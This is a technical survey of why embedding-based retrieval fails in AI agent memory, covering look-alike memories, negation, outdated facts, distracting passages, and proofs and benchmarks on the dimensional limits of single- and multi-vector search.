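Suppose the user asks "Which gym am I a member of?", and give this question the invented vector (2, 6, 3), which has length 7. These are the scores of the five highest entries by inner product:

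| Entry | Message | Vector | Inner product | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Joining Northside Gym | (1, 8, 4) | 62 | 0.98 |
| 3 | Giving up meat | (8, 4, 1) | 43 | 0.68 |
| 1 | The airline meal | (2, 3, 6) | 40 | 0.82 |
| 8 | The omelette pan | (8, 1, 4) | 34 | 0.54 |
| 6 | Cancelling Northside | (0, 4, 3) | 33 | 0.94 |

The cancellation ranks second by cosine. The remark that the gym was "too far to go" moves its vector towards places and travel, and slightly away from the question. With k = 1, the assistant would tell the user that they belong to Northside. With k = 3, both messages reach the prompt, and the model has to infer that the cancellation ended the membership. The cancellation ranks fifth by inner product, so it is missing even at k = 3. BM25 would also rank the sign-up first, because no other message contains the word "gym".

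The vectors for the two addresses, (0, 0, 5) and (0, 0, 4), point the same way, so their cosines are equal for every question. The inner product ranks the old address higher for any question that involves places, only because its vector is longer. The system stored a date with each message, but neither formula uses it.

### Shared words or a shared topic

Helmi attributes drift to shared words, and an encoder can favour texts that repeat the words of the question. That would be an odd failure, though, since developers built encoders to match texts despite differences in wording. The errors that Gao and colleagues published came from related topics instead.

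Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) measured this preference in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*. They turned individual facts that annotators had marked in Wikipedia articles into questions. Each of several tests compared encoder scores on 250 pairs of texts that differed in one respect. In the test of literal matching, both texts contained the answer, but only one spelled the name as the question did. For "When was Seyhun born?", a text that used the name "Seyhun" scored higher than the same text with "Houshang Seyhoun". The encoders also gave higher scores to short texts, texts with the answer near the beginning, and texts that repeated the name.

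Both texts in these pairs answer the question, so preferring one over the other isn't an error. The preference becomes an error when an irrelevant text has all the favoured features. For example, when the question is who publishes the game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the irrelevant text repeats the game's title and adds that it received mixed reviews. The relevant text names the publisher, Ubisoft, but its other eight sentences are about a town in Nigeria.

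Fayyaz and colleagues tested eight models on 250 such pairs. ReasonIR-8B, the best of them, ranked the text with the answer first in 8.0% of the pairs. The multi-vector model ColBERT did so in 7.6%, and the other six in 0.4% to 2.4%.

This constructed example is extreme, and a person skimming the relevant text might also think it was about Nigeria. But agent memories contain similar entries, such as the airline message that mentions the allergy. Most of the encoders date from 2021 to 2023, so the results may overstate the problem for current ones.

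It is hard to separate the errors an encoder makes because of shared words from those it makes because of shared topic, since most look-alike memories have both in common with the question. Fayyaz and colleagues held the topic constant and changed only the spelling of a name, and their results show that exact words still affect encoders. Helmi's description fits BM25 well but fits encoders only in part, because encoders also make errors of topic.

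### Negation

The NevIR benchmark tests how well search models handle negation. Each item has two documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. It also has two questions, and each document answers a different one. A model passes the item only if it ranks the right document higher for both questions.

Guessing at random on each question would pass 25% of the items. A model that ignores negation does worse because it ranks the same document first for both questions, so it gets one right and one wrong and fails the item.

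Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the original test and added newer models. People score 100%.

| Type of model | Items passed |
|---|---|
| TF-IDF, an older formula for lexical search | 2.0% |
| Single-vector encoders | 6.5% to 39.0% |
| Multi-vector retrieval (ColBERT) | 12.8% to 19.8% |
| Rerankers that score one document at a time | 24.9% to 65.2% |
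| Language models that put the two documents in order | 11.4% to 77.3% |

GritLM-7B was the only single-vector encoder to score above chance. The next best, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, passed 22.6% of the items. OpenAI's o3-mini, which processes both documents together with the question, had the highest score overall, at 77.3%.

Training helps only narrowly. One encoder's score on NevIR rose from 11.1% to about 50% after van den Elsen and colleagues trained it on examples from that benchmark. It did not improve on a second benchmark, whose questions exclude something, such as a question about Dutch flowers other than tulips. It also became worse at ranking results for ordinary web queries.

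A real search chooses among many more than two documents. In *Preference Is Not Position*, Bian, Xu and colleagues (2026) searched all 2,081 of NevIR's test passages at once. They combined the scores of a recent Qwen3 encoder, BM25 and a model that learns weights for words, and got both questions right for only 10.8% of 1,363 pairs. On average, the right passage ranked 4.0 and its near-opposite ranked 4.2.

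An agent that retrieves five or ten entries would therefore usually get both the correct version and the one that contradicts it in its prompt. Bian and colleagues then had Qwen3-14B, a language model, grade the first 20 passages one at a time, which raised the share of correct pairs to 59.0%. They took the weights for the combined search from a system built for an unrelated Chinese collection, so better weights might have raised the first figure somewhat. Neither figure is comparable with those in the table because the setting differs.

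Encoders do seem to register a negation faintly. *NSFL* (2026) proposes a way to amplify it, using the score S of a document d for a question q₁ and for its negated form q₂:

new score = 2 · S(q₂, d) − S(q₁, d)

Here is how it works with invented numbers. Document A answers the plain question and document B answers the negated one.

| | Plain question | Negated question | New score for the negated question |
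|---|---|---|---|
| Document A | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Document B | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

The encoder wrongly ranks A first for the negated question, but the negation lowers A's score and raises B's. Doubling that small change puts B first. On NevIR, this raised the share of items passed by 19% to 25%. The method needs a version of every negated question without the negation, so some other component would have to recognise the negation and write that version.

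A third test, from October 2026, shows how little a reversed claim changes a vector search. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model reverse one claim in a document and leave the rest unchanged. In one document, a sentence saying that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one saying that it often remains elevated. They made 63,372 pairs of original and altered documents. For each search method, they compared scores only for pairs in which both versions ranked in the top 1,000 results for the topic. That left 28,952 pairs for BM25, 47,054 for Qwen3-Embedding-8B and 43,942 for a recent encoder from Jina.

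Qwen3-Embedding-8B scored the original higher in 56.0% of its pairs, and the two scores typically differed by about 0.01. The Jina encoder scored the original higher in 52.2%. BM25 did so in 68.8% of its pairs, and in 83.9% of those where the edit changed less than 2% of the text.

Abrishamchian and colleagues conclude that BM25 distinguishes the two versions better. But the queries were topics and did not ask whether the claim was true, so neither version was a wrong result. BM25 has no representation of negation either, and probably preferred the originals because the edits removed words that appeared in the topic. The experiment is better evidence that encoders place a claim and its opposite very close together than that lexical search handles negation well.

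### Facts that have changed

An append-only memory keeps every version of a fact. In *Mandol*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe a user who first wants a flat in the suburbs and later wants one in a city school district. Recommendations should follow only the later wish, but both messages match a question about housing. They argue that similarity search therefore retrieves conflicting and redundant memories as well as noise.

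Yadav (2026), in *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory*, found that similarity doesn't distinguish an update from a repetition, so comparing a new message with existing entries when the system stores it may not catch such changes. Statements that contradicted a stored fact had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 with it, and paraphrases of the fact averaged 0.80. Changing a timeout from 1,800 to 3,600 seconds alters one number, while a paraphrase can alter most of the words. The comparison used only 22 contradictions and 32 paraphrases.

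Yadav also tested plain retrieval on code, settings and software versions that had changed. Depending on the test, the model gave the outdated value in 15% to 40% of cases when it had to answer, and in 5% to 30% when it could decline. Each test had only 20 to 30 cases, the answering model was small, and Yadav develops a competing memory product.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) is a larger test, built from 892 Wikidata facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as a cyclist's team or the holder of an office. Murshed wrote each version of a fact as a short statement, stored the year only as metadata, and asked for the current version. On the 468 facts set aside for testing, cosine search with a small encoder ranked an outdated version first for 53.0% of the questions, and BM25 for 59.2%.

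Each fact has about two versions, so these rates are close to what choosing between them at random would give. A better encoder would not help much, because the statements themselves rarely show which is newer. Sorting the first two results by date put the current version first for 92.5% of the questions. The failure therefore comes from ignoring the date, and a flat store that keeps dates can correct much of it.

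In conversation, people often signal a change, as in "we've moved" or "I've cancelled", which gives the answering model a clue that Wikidata facts lack. But they also tend to name something in full only once. Murshed tested this by shortening the name in every statement after the first, for example from "Marcelo Ebrard" to "Ebrard". The share of questions for which cosine search ranked a current version first fell from 46.4% to 11.1%. For BM25, it fell from 40.0% to 6.2%.

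The questions still used the full name, which only the oldest statement was certain to contain. Retrieval that favors literal matches therefore also favors old information. The same pattern appears in the gym messages, where the sign-up contains "Northside Gym" and the cancellation contains just "Northside".

Memory systems that rewrite what they store don't reliably avoid the problem. On 150 of the facts, answers based on plain cosine search were right 57.3% of the time. Mem0, a widely used memory system, scored 62.7% with version 2.0.11 and 72.0% with an older version. LangMem, another such system, scored 83.3% or 61.3%, depending on which language model maintained its store. Graphiti, which keeps dated facts in a graph, scored 59.3% because its default search ignored the dates.

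### Related lures and near-identical memories

A test from June 2026 seems to measure semantic drift more directly than any of these. In *eMEM*, Rasheed and Kabtoul (2026) built a robot memory that combines similarity search with word matching, locations, times, summaries and a list of known objects. They compared it with an agent that had only similarity search and a time filter. The full system averaged 80.7 out of 100 over eight tests, compared with 61.6 for the limited agent. On a test of false memories, the full system scored 84.2 and the limited agent 57.9.

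The false-memory test comes from psychology and is named after James Deese, Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott. People study a list of related words, such as "bed", "rest", "tired" and "dream". Many later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. Psychologists call the missing word a lure.

In the robot version, the agent receives descriptions of the rooms in a simulated house. The testers choose four objects that are in only one room and add a lure, a similar object that isn't there. For a kitchen with a sink, a fridge and a kettle, the lure could be a microwave. The agent then has to say whether each object is in the room.

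Lures are difficult for top-k retrieval because the search always returns the closest entries, even when none of them answers the question. When asked about a microwave, it returns the entries for the kettle and the fridge, and the model must then infer from them that the kitchen has no microwave.

The result is weaker evidence against vectors than the 26-point fall suggests. The false-memory test had 19 questions in this comparison, so the fall amounts to about five questions. The simpler agent also lacked the object list, summaries and search by location, any of which could help establish that something is absent. In another comparison, Rasheed and Kabtoul kept the full system but switched off word matching, which helps separate these causes.

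| Test | Questions | Full system | Similarity search and time filter only | Full system without word matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related lures | 19 | 84.2 | 57.9 | 89.5 |
| Which of two similar houses an object was in | 53 | 67.9 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Which perception model reported an object | 22 | 83.0 | 61.4 | 47.7 |
| When in a series of tours an object first appeared | 13 | 69.2 | 69.2 | 15.4 |
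| Average of all eight tests | | 80.7 | 61.6 | 68.7 |

The missing tools are more likely than similarity scoring to have caused the 26-point fall. When the full system ranked by vectors alone, it did not accept more lures, and its score rose by the equivalent of one question.

Without word matching, the system did much worse at finding one particular observation among many nearly identical ones. Rasheed and Kabtoul explain that such observations are almost equally similar to the question, so the right one doesn't reliably rank at the top, but a specific word can distinguish it from the others. Some tree-shaped memories, such as xMemory, try to solve this problem of near-duplicates by grouping similar entries.

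The explanation is plausible but doesn't account for the whole table. The agent with only similarity search and a time filter scored 69.2 on tour order, as high as the full system. If vector ranking alone caused the drop to 15.4, that agent should have scored low too. With 13 questions, chance could explain much of the difference, as could the model's choice of tools.

Some of the robot's failures happened because the right memory was worded too differently from the query. The agent could not find "the stool" when the robot had described it as "bar seating". Vector search can also make the opposite error and rank an irrelevant entry too high because it shares a name with the query.

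### What look-alikes do to the answer

Drift would matter less if the answering model simply ignored irrelevant entries. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how well models do this. They gave a model a question and one irrelevant passage, and told it to decline if the passage did not contain the answer. The distracting effect of the passage is

1 − P(the model declines | question, passage)

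The score is 0 for a passage that the model always identifies as useless, and 1 for one that always leads the model to answer. Amiraz and colleagues called a passage hard if it scored above 0.8 and weak if it scored below 0.2. They then put one hard or weak passage in the prompt next to the passage containing the right answer.

| Model | Accuracy with the right passage only | Points lost to a weak distractor | Points lost to a hard distractor |
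|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.6% | 3.2 | 11.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.6% | 0.5 | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81.1% | 1.0 | 5.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 82.4% | 2.0 | 8.7 |

A hard distractor lowered the scores of all seven models tested by 5.9 to 11.5 percentage points. These models are now old, but a much larger one was also affected.

Amiraz and colleagues had a language model write passages related to a question, and those that only shared its topic did the least harm. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, one such passage gives his son's birthday. Passages that suggested a wrong answer did more harm, even when they cast doubt on it. A small model asked which film features Willie Nelson's "On the Road Again" answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*, although its prompt contained both the right passage and one saying that many people wrongly name that film.

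Irrelevant passages that a good search retrieves often mislead the answering model. The higher an irrelevant passage ranked, the more distracting it was on average, and adding a reranker increased this effect among the first five results. Rerankers also move relevant passages up, so this doesn't mean they make answers worse overall.

*Beyond RAG vs. Long-Context* (2025) describes passages that each lead a model to the right answer alone but to a wrong one together. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The more similar a distractor was to the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they were. Longer distractors did not make them write more, so the models appear to have mistaken similar texts for useful ones.

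*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) kept the prompt length fixed while increasing the share of hard distractors. For most models and datasets, a disproportionate part of the accuracy loss came with the first 10% of hard distractors. Removing most of the look-alikes may therefore help less than expected if a few hard ones remain.

These experiments used general question answering. For agent memory, the clearest measurement comes from Murshed, who compared a store that overwrote old versions of facts with one that kept them. For each of the 468 questions, both stores returned the same first result, which was a current version of the fact 98.9% of the time. The next four results from the store that kept old versions almost always included an outdated one.

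| Store and search | Qwen2.5 14B, no dates | Qwen2.5 14B, with dates | GLM-4.6, no dates | GLM-4.6, with dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old versions overwritten | 98.3% | 98.3% | 97.9% | 97.2% |
| Old versions kept, same first result | 32.7% | 98.3% | 68.4% | 95.7% |
| Plain cosine search | 55.8% | 95.9% | 61.1% | 95.7% |

Without dates, the outdated statements in second to fifth place lowered one model's score by 65.6 points and the other's by 29.5. Any measure based only on the first result would have rated the two stores equal. Recall@5 would not have revealed the problem either, because the store that kept everything nearly always had the current version among its five results.

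The order in which the model read the results also mattered. Sorting the top results by date made the Qwen model's answers 22.9 points worse than with plain cosine search, even though the current version usually came first. When Murshed reversed the order in which the model read the same five results, sorting by date instead improved its answers by 13.9 points.

Adding the year to each statement nearly closed the gap. It also brought plain cosine search to about 96% with both models, although that search still ranked an outdated version first for more than half of the questions. Most of the harm in this test therefore came from hiding the dates from the model. A developer can fix that without changing the search, but only if the store records the right dates and returns them with its entries. Neither of the two Mem0 versions that Murshed tested returned a date showing when a fact was valid.

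## Whether the limits come from the vectors or from training

Plain vector search often misses a memory that matters only by implication, and it can rank an outdated fact above the current one. One possible explanation is that a vector of fixed size cannot hold all the distinctions that searches need. In that case better training cannot help, and the fix would be longer vectors or another way of scoring. The other is that good vectors exist but training fails to find them, which would call for better training data and methods.

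### The argument that some searches must fail

Most recent work on this question responds to Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*. They released the paper in August 2025 and revised it substantially for a conference in 2026. Their argument goes like this:

1. A user may want any set of k entries. A request with "or" in it can join two entries that have nothing in common.
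2. If the number of dimensions is fixed and the store is large enough, no arrangement of vectors can return every set of k entries with a clear margin.
3. Therefore some requests must fail, however good the encoder's training was.

The invented memory of eight messages has 28 possible pairs. Some are natural to ask for together, such as the messages about joining the gym and cancelling the membership, while others, such as those about the omelette pan and the old address, would hardly ever come up together. The number of possible sets grows very quickly with the size of the memory. A memory of 10,000 entries has about 2.7 × 10³³ different sets of ten.

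### The bound and its proof

Suppose there are n entries, and that every entry vector v and every query vector u has d dimensions and length 1. A query returns a set S with margin γ if every entry in S scores at least 2γ higher than every entry outside it. Weller and colleagues prove that if every set of k entries can be returned with margin γ, then

d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k entries. The proof shows that the query vectors have to keep a certain distance from one another, and then works out how many of them fit into the space.

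1. Take two different sets S and T, with query vectors u_S and u_T. Some entry i is in S but not in T, and some entry j is in T but not in S.
2. The first query scores i at least 2γ above j, and the second scores j at least 2γ above i. So u_S · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 2γ and u_T · (vⱼ − vᵢ) ≥ 2γ.
3. Adding the two inequalities gives (u_S − u_T) · (vᵢ − vⱼ) ≥ 4γ.
4. An inner product is never larger than the product of the two lengths. Both entry vectors have length 1, so the length of vᵢ − vⱼ is at most 2. The length of u_S − u_T is therefore at least 2γ, which means that any two query vectors are at least 2γ apart.
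5. Draw a ball of radius γ around each query vector. These balls don't overlap, and they all lie inside one large ball of radius 1 + γ around the origin.
6. In d dimensions, the volume of a ball is proportional to its radius to the power d. The small balls together cannot have more volume than the large one, so C(n, k) · γᵈ ≤ (1 + γ)ᵈ.
7. Dividing by γᵈ gives C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

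Weller and colleagues use γ = 0.1, a lead of 0.2 for the relevant entries, which they consider roughly normal for current encoders. The denominator is then log 11, or about 2.40. For 46 entries and k = 2 there are 1,035 pairs, and log 1,035 is about 6.94. Dividing gives 2.9, so the vectors need at least 3 dimensions. Here are some of the other values:

| Entries | k = 2 | k = 10 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
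| 100 | 4 | 13 | – |
| 10,000 | 8 | 33 | 233 |
| 1,000,000 | 12 | 52 | 425 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 19 | 90 | 809 |

Embeddings for web search usually have fewer than 1,000 dimensions, and the largest in research have about 4,096. An agent that retrieves ten memories at a time from a store of 10,000 needs at least 33 dimensions, so the bound hardly affects it. With 1,024 dimensions and k = 10, the bound doesn't rule anything out until the store has about 10¹⁰⁷ entries. But because it is only a lower bound, 33 dimensions may still be too few for 10,000 entries.

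### Why the proof needs a margin

The August 2025 version had a different proof, without a margin. It used the sign rank, which is the smallest number of dimensions in which every relevant entry can have a positive score and every irrelevant entry a negative one. That proof was correct, but it could not support the claim that larger stores need more dimensions. Mathematicians had shown in 1985 that when every set of k entries must be retrievable, the sign rank depends on k and not on the number of entries. Weller and colleagues moved the sign-rank proof to an appendix and replaced it with the bound that has a margin.

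For pairs, the construction behind the 1985 result is short enough to show. Number the entries 1, 2, 3 and so on, and give entry t the vector (1, t, t², t³, t⁴). To return messages 2 and 6 from the invented memory, the two about the gym, use the query vector (−134.0625, 188, −87.5, 16, −1). Its inner product with entry t works out as

−(t − 1.5)(t − 2.5)(t − 5.5)(t − 6.5)

This is about 3.9 for entries 2 and 6, and negative for all other whole numbers. A similar query vector exists for each of the other pairs, so five numbers per entry are enough to return any pair, whether there are eight messages or eight million. For sets of k entries, 2k + 1 numbers are enough.

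Such vectors would be useless in practice, because the scores become almost equal once all the vectors have length 1. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) calculated a margin that a careful version of this construction is guaranteed to reach. For 10,000 entries and k = 10, it is less than 10⁻⁸⁶. Ordinary computer arithmetic would round that to zero, and a tiny change in an entry's vector could reverse the ranking. Any useful claim about dimensions must therefore specify the margin.

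### The best margin and the dimensions it takes

Even with unlimited dimensions, the margin has an upper limit. If every entry has its own axis, and the query for a set of k entries is the sum of their axes scaled to length 1, then each entry in the set scores 1/√k and every other entry scores 0. The margin is half the gap, or 1/(2√k), which is about 0.16 for k = 10. Bangachev and colleagues prove that in large stores no arrangement gives a noticeably larger margin.

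A margin of 0.1 for every set is therefore possible only up to about k = 25, whatever the number of dimensions. No vectors could achieve what the last column of the table above describes, because the required margin is too large.

Their main result is that vectors can come close to the best margin with a number of dimensions that grows as

k log(n/k)

and that no slower growth is possible. For k = 10, going from ten thousand entries to a billion multiplies this by only 2.7. The theorem leaves a constant factor open, so it gives the rate of growth and not the exact size an encoder should have.

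The proof starts with vectors that have the best margin in any number of dimensions, then projects the entry vectors onto a much smaller number of random directions. It doesn't need to project the queries, because a geometric lemma shows that suitable ones still exist. Once the vector of every irrelevant entry is multiplied by −1, a query with margin m exists exactly when no weighted average of all the entry vectors is shorter than m. The projection hardly changes the lengths of these averages. Earlier proofs also projected the queries, and their results were weaker because the number of possible queries is enormous.

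### How well freely adjusted vectors do

A proof that good vectors exist does not show that a training method can find them. Weller and colleagues tested whether training could do so in the most favourable setting they could think of. They left out text and adjusted the entry and query vectors directly, using the right answers for every possible pair. A real encoder can't do this because it has to compute its vectors from words.

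With 12 dimensions, this worked for 46 entries, for which the bound is 3. For 100 entries it took more than 18 dimensions, compared with a bound of 4. Weller and colleagues ran the test for 4 to 45 dimensions, fitted a curve to the results, and extended it to the sizes of real embeddings. By that estimate, 1,024 dimensions are enough for every pair from about 4 million entries, and 4,096 for every pair from about 250 million. They conclude that these limits are too low for web search. The limits are high enough for one user's memory, at least for pairs.

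The need for extra dimensions depends on the training method. Weller and colleagues used InfoNCE, a common loss function that compares the score of a right answer with the scores of all other entries. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a sigmoid loss, which treats each pair of query and entry as a separate yes-or-no decision. With this loss, training separated all the pairs with close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum, almost regardless of the number of entries. It also produced larger margins than InfoNCE in the same number of dimensions. Bangachev and colleagues did not test this on encoders that read text, where InfoNCE might have other advantages.

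### LIMIT, a simple test that encoders fail

Weller and colleagues also built a benchmark called LIMIT to test whether real encoders fail on simple requests. It contains 50,000 short profiles, each of which gives an invented name and lists fewer than 50 things the person likes. Each of the 1,000 queries has the form "Who likes X?", and exactly two people like X.

All the correct answers come from the same 46 profiles. These form 1,035 possible pairs, and nearly every pair is the answer to some query. The other profiles only make the search harder, and a small version of the benchmark leaves them out.

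| Search method | Recall@2, 46 profiles | Recall@100, 50,000 profiles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Embedding | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 19.4% | 3.3% |
| E5-Mistral | 29.5% | 8.3% |
| Gemini Embedding | 33.7% | 10.0% |
| GritLM | 38.4% | 12.9% |
| Promptriever | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| GTE-ModernColBERT (multi-vector) | 83.5% | 54.8% |
| BM25 | 97.8% | 93.6% |

Every single-vector encoder scored below 20% on the full version, even when it could return a hundred results to find two profiles. The task is not hard for a model that can read the texts. On the 46-profile version, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 1,000 queries correctly when given the profiles and queries in one prompt.

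Weller and colleagues take these results as a sign that dimension limits encoders, because scores rose as the vectors got longer. Gemini's recall@100, for example, went from 0.3% with 128 dimensions to 10.0% with 3,072. But they shortened the vectors by cutting off the end, which discards part of what the encoder has stored. The low scores of the shortened vectors are therefore poor evidence that the full vectors are too short. Qwen3 Embedding, E5-Mistral, GritLM and Promptriever all have 4,096 dimensions, yet their recall@100 ranges from 4.8% to 18.9%, so something other than dimension must account for the difference. Weller and colleagues suggest that Promptriever does better because its training included more varied instructions.

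Twelve dimensions were enough for the 46 entries in the small version of the test, but real encoders with hundreds of times as many still fail on it. Weller and colleagues acknowledge that this also suggests weaknesses beyond the number of dimensions.

They also tested whether the encoders did poorly only because they had not been trained on this kind of text. Training one on similar queries about other things that people like raised its recall@10 on the real test from near zero to at most 2.8%, so unfamiliar text is not the main problem. When they trained it on the test queries themselves, recall@10 reached 98.4% with only 32 dimensions. Vectors of 32 dimensions can therefore represent nearly all of the benchmark's correct matches if the encoder has been trained on the test queries.

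BM25's success depends on the question and the profile using the same word. In another version of the small test, Weller and colleagues replaced the names of things in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and it did worse than most of the encoders. Qwen3's score fell by 38.9%. An agent that switched from vectors to BM25 because of the original LIMIT scores would do badly whenever a user rephrased something.

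LIMIT is also unusual because its queries share relevant documents far more than those of ordinary benchmarks. On a measure of this overlap, it scores 28.5, while four other collections score less than 0.6. People don't normally ask an agent for almost every possible pair of its memories. An encoder's score on LIMIT also seems unrelated to its score on BEIR, a widely used collection of search tasks.

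The profiles do resemble agent memories in that each packs dozens of unrelated facts into one vector, as an agent does when it stores a whole session as one entry. *LIMIT* does not isolate the effect of this packing, but *Training-Free Lexical-Dense Fusion for Conversational-Memory Retrieval* (2026) does, using the LoCoMo dialogues. It compares two ways of scoring a session from the same turn vectors. Across six encoders, scoring by the best-matching turn ranked the right session first 13.5 to 23.7 percentage points more often than averaging the turns. The encoders had no extra training and no extra dimensions per vector, so averaging alone had hidden much of the information they had captured.

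### How much the stored vectors would allow

*On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (S, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that dimension alone cannot explain the failures on LIMIT, because 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return any k entries. That argument is not sufficient by itself, because the margins are tiny. A more direct test is to ask how good a search over a real encoder's vectors could be.

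Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, did this in October 2026 for 20 collections: LIMIT, the twelve parts of BRIGHT and seven from BEIR. They kept the document vectors fixed. For each query, they looked for the vector that would best separate the relevant documents from the rest, using the known right answers. The method, a ranking support vector machine, dates from around 2000. For a query vector x, a relevant document vector p and an irrelevant one r, it tries to satisfy

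x · (p − r) ≥ 1

for every such pair. When this isn't possible, it allows some pairs to fall short by an amount ξ, and it minimises

½‖x‖² + α Σ ξ

where the constant α sets how much each shortfall counts. If every ξ is zero, the vector ranks all the relevant documents first. In any case its recall shows what the stored vectors can support at the least, since an even better query vector may exist.

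They then trained real query encoders on about 70% of the queries in most collections and tested them on the rest. Recall here is the share of relevant documents found when the search returns as many results as there are relevant documents. The first three columns of figures are for Qwen3-Embedding-4B, with 2,560 dimensions, and the last is for GTE-ModernColBERT. The figures for BRIGHT are averages over its twelve parts.

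| Collection | Supported by the stored vectors | Trained encoder, training queries | Trained encoder, new queries | Multi-vector model, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMIT | 100% | 100% | 6.8% | 99.8% |
| BRIGHT | 98.1% | 98.2% | 24.5% | 17.6% |
| SciFact (BEIR) | 100% | 100% | 76.6% | 76.0% |
| TREC-COVID (BEIR) | 73.7% | 58.3% | 47.0% | 28.4% |

For most collections, the stored vectors could support recall above 95%, even when they came from DistilBERT, a small encoder with 768 dimensions. On new queries, however, the trained encoders rarely exceeded 50%. The main exception to the 95% figure is TREC-COVID, whose queries each have several hundred relevant documents. This fits the theory, in which difficulty grows mainly with the number of relevant entries per query (k) and only slowly with the total number of entries.

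These ceilings are generous because the method fits a new vector to each query using the correct answers, and 2,560 adjustable numbers are a lot to rank about five documents at the top. A high ceiling proves that the positions of the documents don't prevent good results, but not that an encoder could work out the right query vector from the text.

The fall on BRIGHT from 98.2% to 24.5% is also weaker evidence than it looks, because each part had only 53 to 135 training queries, few enough that a large model could nearly memorize them. Wikum and colleagues acknowledge that the gap depends partly on how they trained the encoders. Other teams have doubled the best single-vector scores on BRIGHT with more suitable training, which suggests that at least some of the gap can close.

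LIMIT gives a cleaner comparison, because both models trained on the same 700 queries. The single-vector encoder learned those queries perfectly but found 6.8% of the answers to new ones, while the multi-vector model found 99.8%. A likely reason is that the multi-vector model compares each word of the query directly with each word of the profile, so it needs to learn very little, whereas the single-vector encoder has to learn how to represent every possible liking in its 2,560 numbers. On BRIGHT, where a relevant document may share few words with the query, the multi-vector model had no such advantage and did somewhat worse than Qwen3.

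### A case where good vectors exist but training cannot find them

Wikum and colleagues also prove that this kind of gap can be impossible for a broad class of training methods to close. In their invented search task, a query is a set of keywords from a list of P, and every document has a short binary code. A hidden rule gives each query a code too, with each digit determined by whether the query contains an odd or even number of certain keywords. A document is relevant if its code differs from the query's in at most a few digits.

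If a digit depends on "waterproof" and "insulated", then adding either word alone to a query flips the digit, and adding both leaves it unchanged. "Waterproof insulated jacket" and "lightweight waterproof jacket" can therefore retrieve different documents, although they share most of their words. A small neural network that implements the rule can compute the right query vector every time.

The difficulty is in learning the rule. The theorem covers methods that use the training data only through averages, such as how often a keyword occurs together with a certain digit. There are exponentially many possible rules, and any two of them agree on the code for a random query only as often as they would by chance. Each average is practically the same under all of the rules, so computing it rules out very few of them. To do even slightly better than random guessing, such a method needs a number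 of averages that grows exponentially with P.

The theorem does not cover all learning methods. A method that can look at individual examples needs only about 2P of them to recover the rule with simple algebra. The theorem applies to the usual training of neural networks only under certain conditions on precision and the number of examples in each step. People's questions also don't depend on whether they use an odd number of keywords. The theorem shows that training can fail to find good vectors even when they exist, but not how often this happens with real memories.

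### What several vectors can express that one cannot

Multi-vector retrieval did much better than single-vector retrieval on LIMIT. Several proofs from 2026 address whether this advantage is fundamental. They use the usual multi-vector score, which is the sum of the best matches for each query vector, but divide it by the number of query vectors, which doesn't change the ranking.

If a document has m vectors with d numbers each, one long vector with m × d numbers takes up the same space. If that long vector could always reproduce the scores, multi-vector retrieval would have no advantage except convenience. In June 2026, Jayaram (2026), in *Multi-Vector Embeddings are Provably More Expressive than Single Vector Embeddings*, ruled this out. There are collections for which single vectors that reproduce every score to within ε need at least

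(ε²m)^(c/ε)

dimensions, for some constant c. The smaller the permitted error, the higher the power. An existing method called MUVERA, which turns a set of vectors into one long vector, needs a power of m in the order of 1/ε². A month later, Jayaram, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Dimension Lower Bounds for Single-Vector Embeddings of Maximum Inner Product Similarity*, raised the lower bound until it nearly matched. Halving the permitted error therefore roughly quadruples the exponent, and no cleverer conversion can avoid this in the worst case.

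However, a search only has to put the relevant entries first, not reproduce their scores. *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues, August 2026) shows that this difference matters. It constructs single vectors of moderate size that rank every relevant document above every irrelevant one in the same collection Jayaram used in his first proof.

They then found another family of searches in which ranking is hard too. Each query has several requirements, and a document can meet each requirement in several ways. For example, an agent might be asked, "Which restaurants near home or the office serve vegetarian or vegan food?" With multi-vector scoring, the query has one vector per requirement. The maximum works like "or", since one match is enough to meet a requirement. The sum works like "and", since the total is highest only when every requirement is met. If one of m requirements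 fails, the score is at most (m − 1)/m of the full score, which is half when there are two requirements.

In this family, the size of the multi-vector representation grows as m⁶, while the number of dimensions that single vectors need grows exponentially with m. This doesn't contradict the result that 2k + 1 dimensions are enough to return k documents, because k is extremely large here. The theorem also describes growth rather than practical sizes. Even for two requirements, each vector in its construction has more than 770 million numbers.

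To see whether real encoders have the same difficulty, Agarwal and colleagues built a shopping benchmark called ANDOR, which has 50,000 product descriptions. A typical query covers seven to nine categories, such as colour, material and fit, and lists the acceptable options in each. A product has to match at least one option in every category. Exactly two products do, and at least 24 others fail in only one category.

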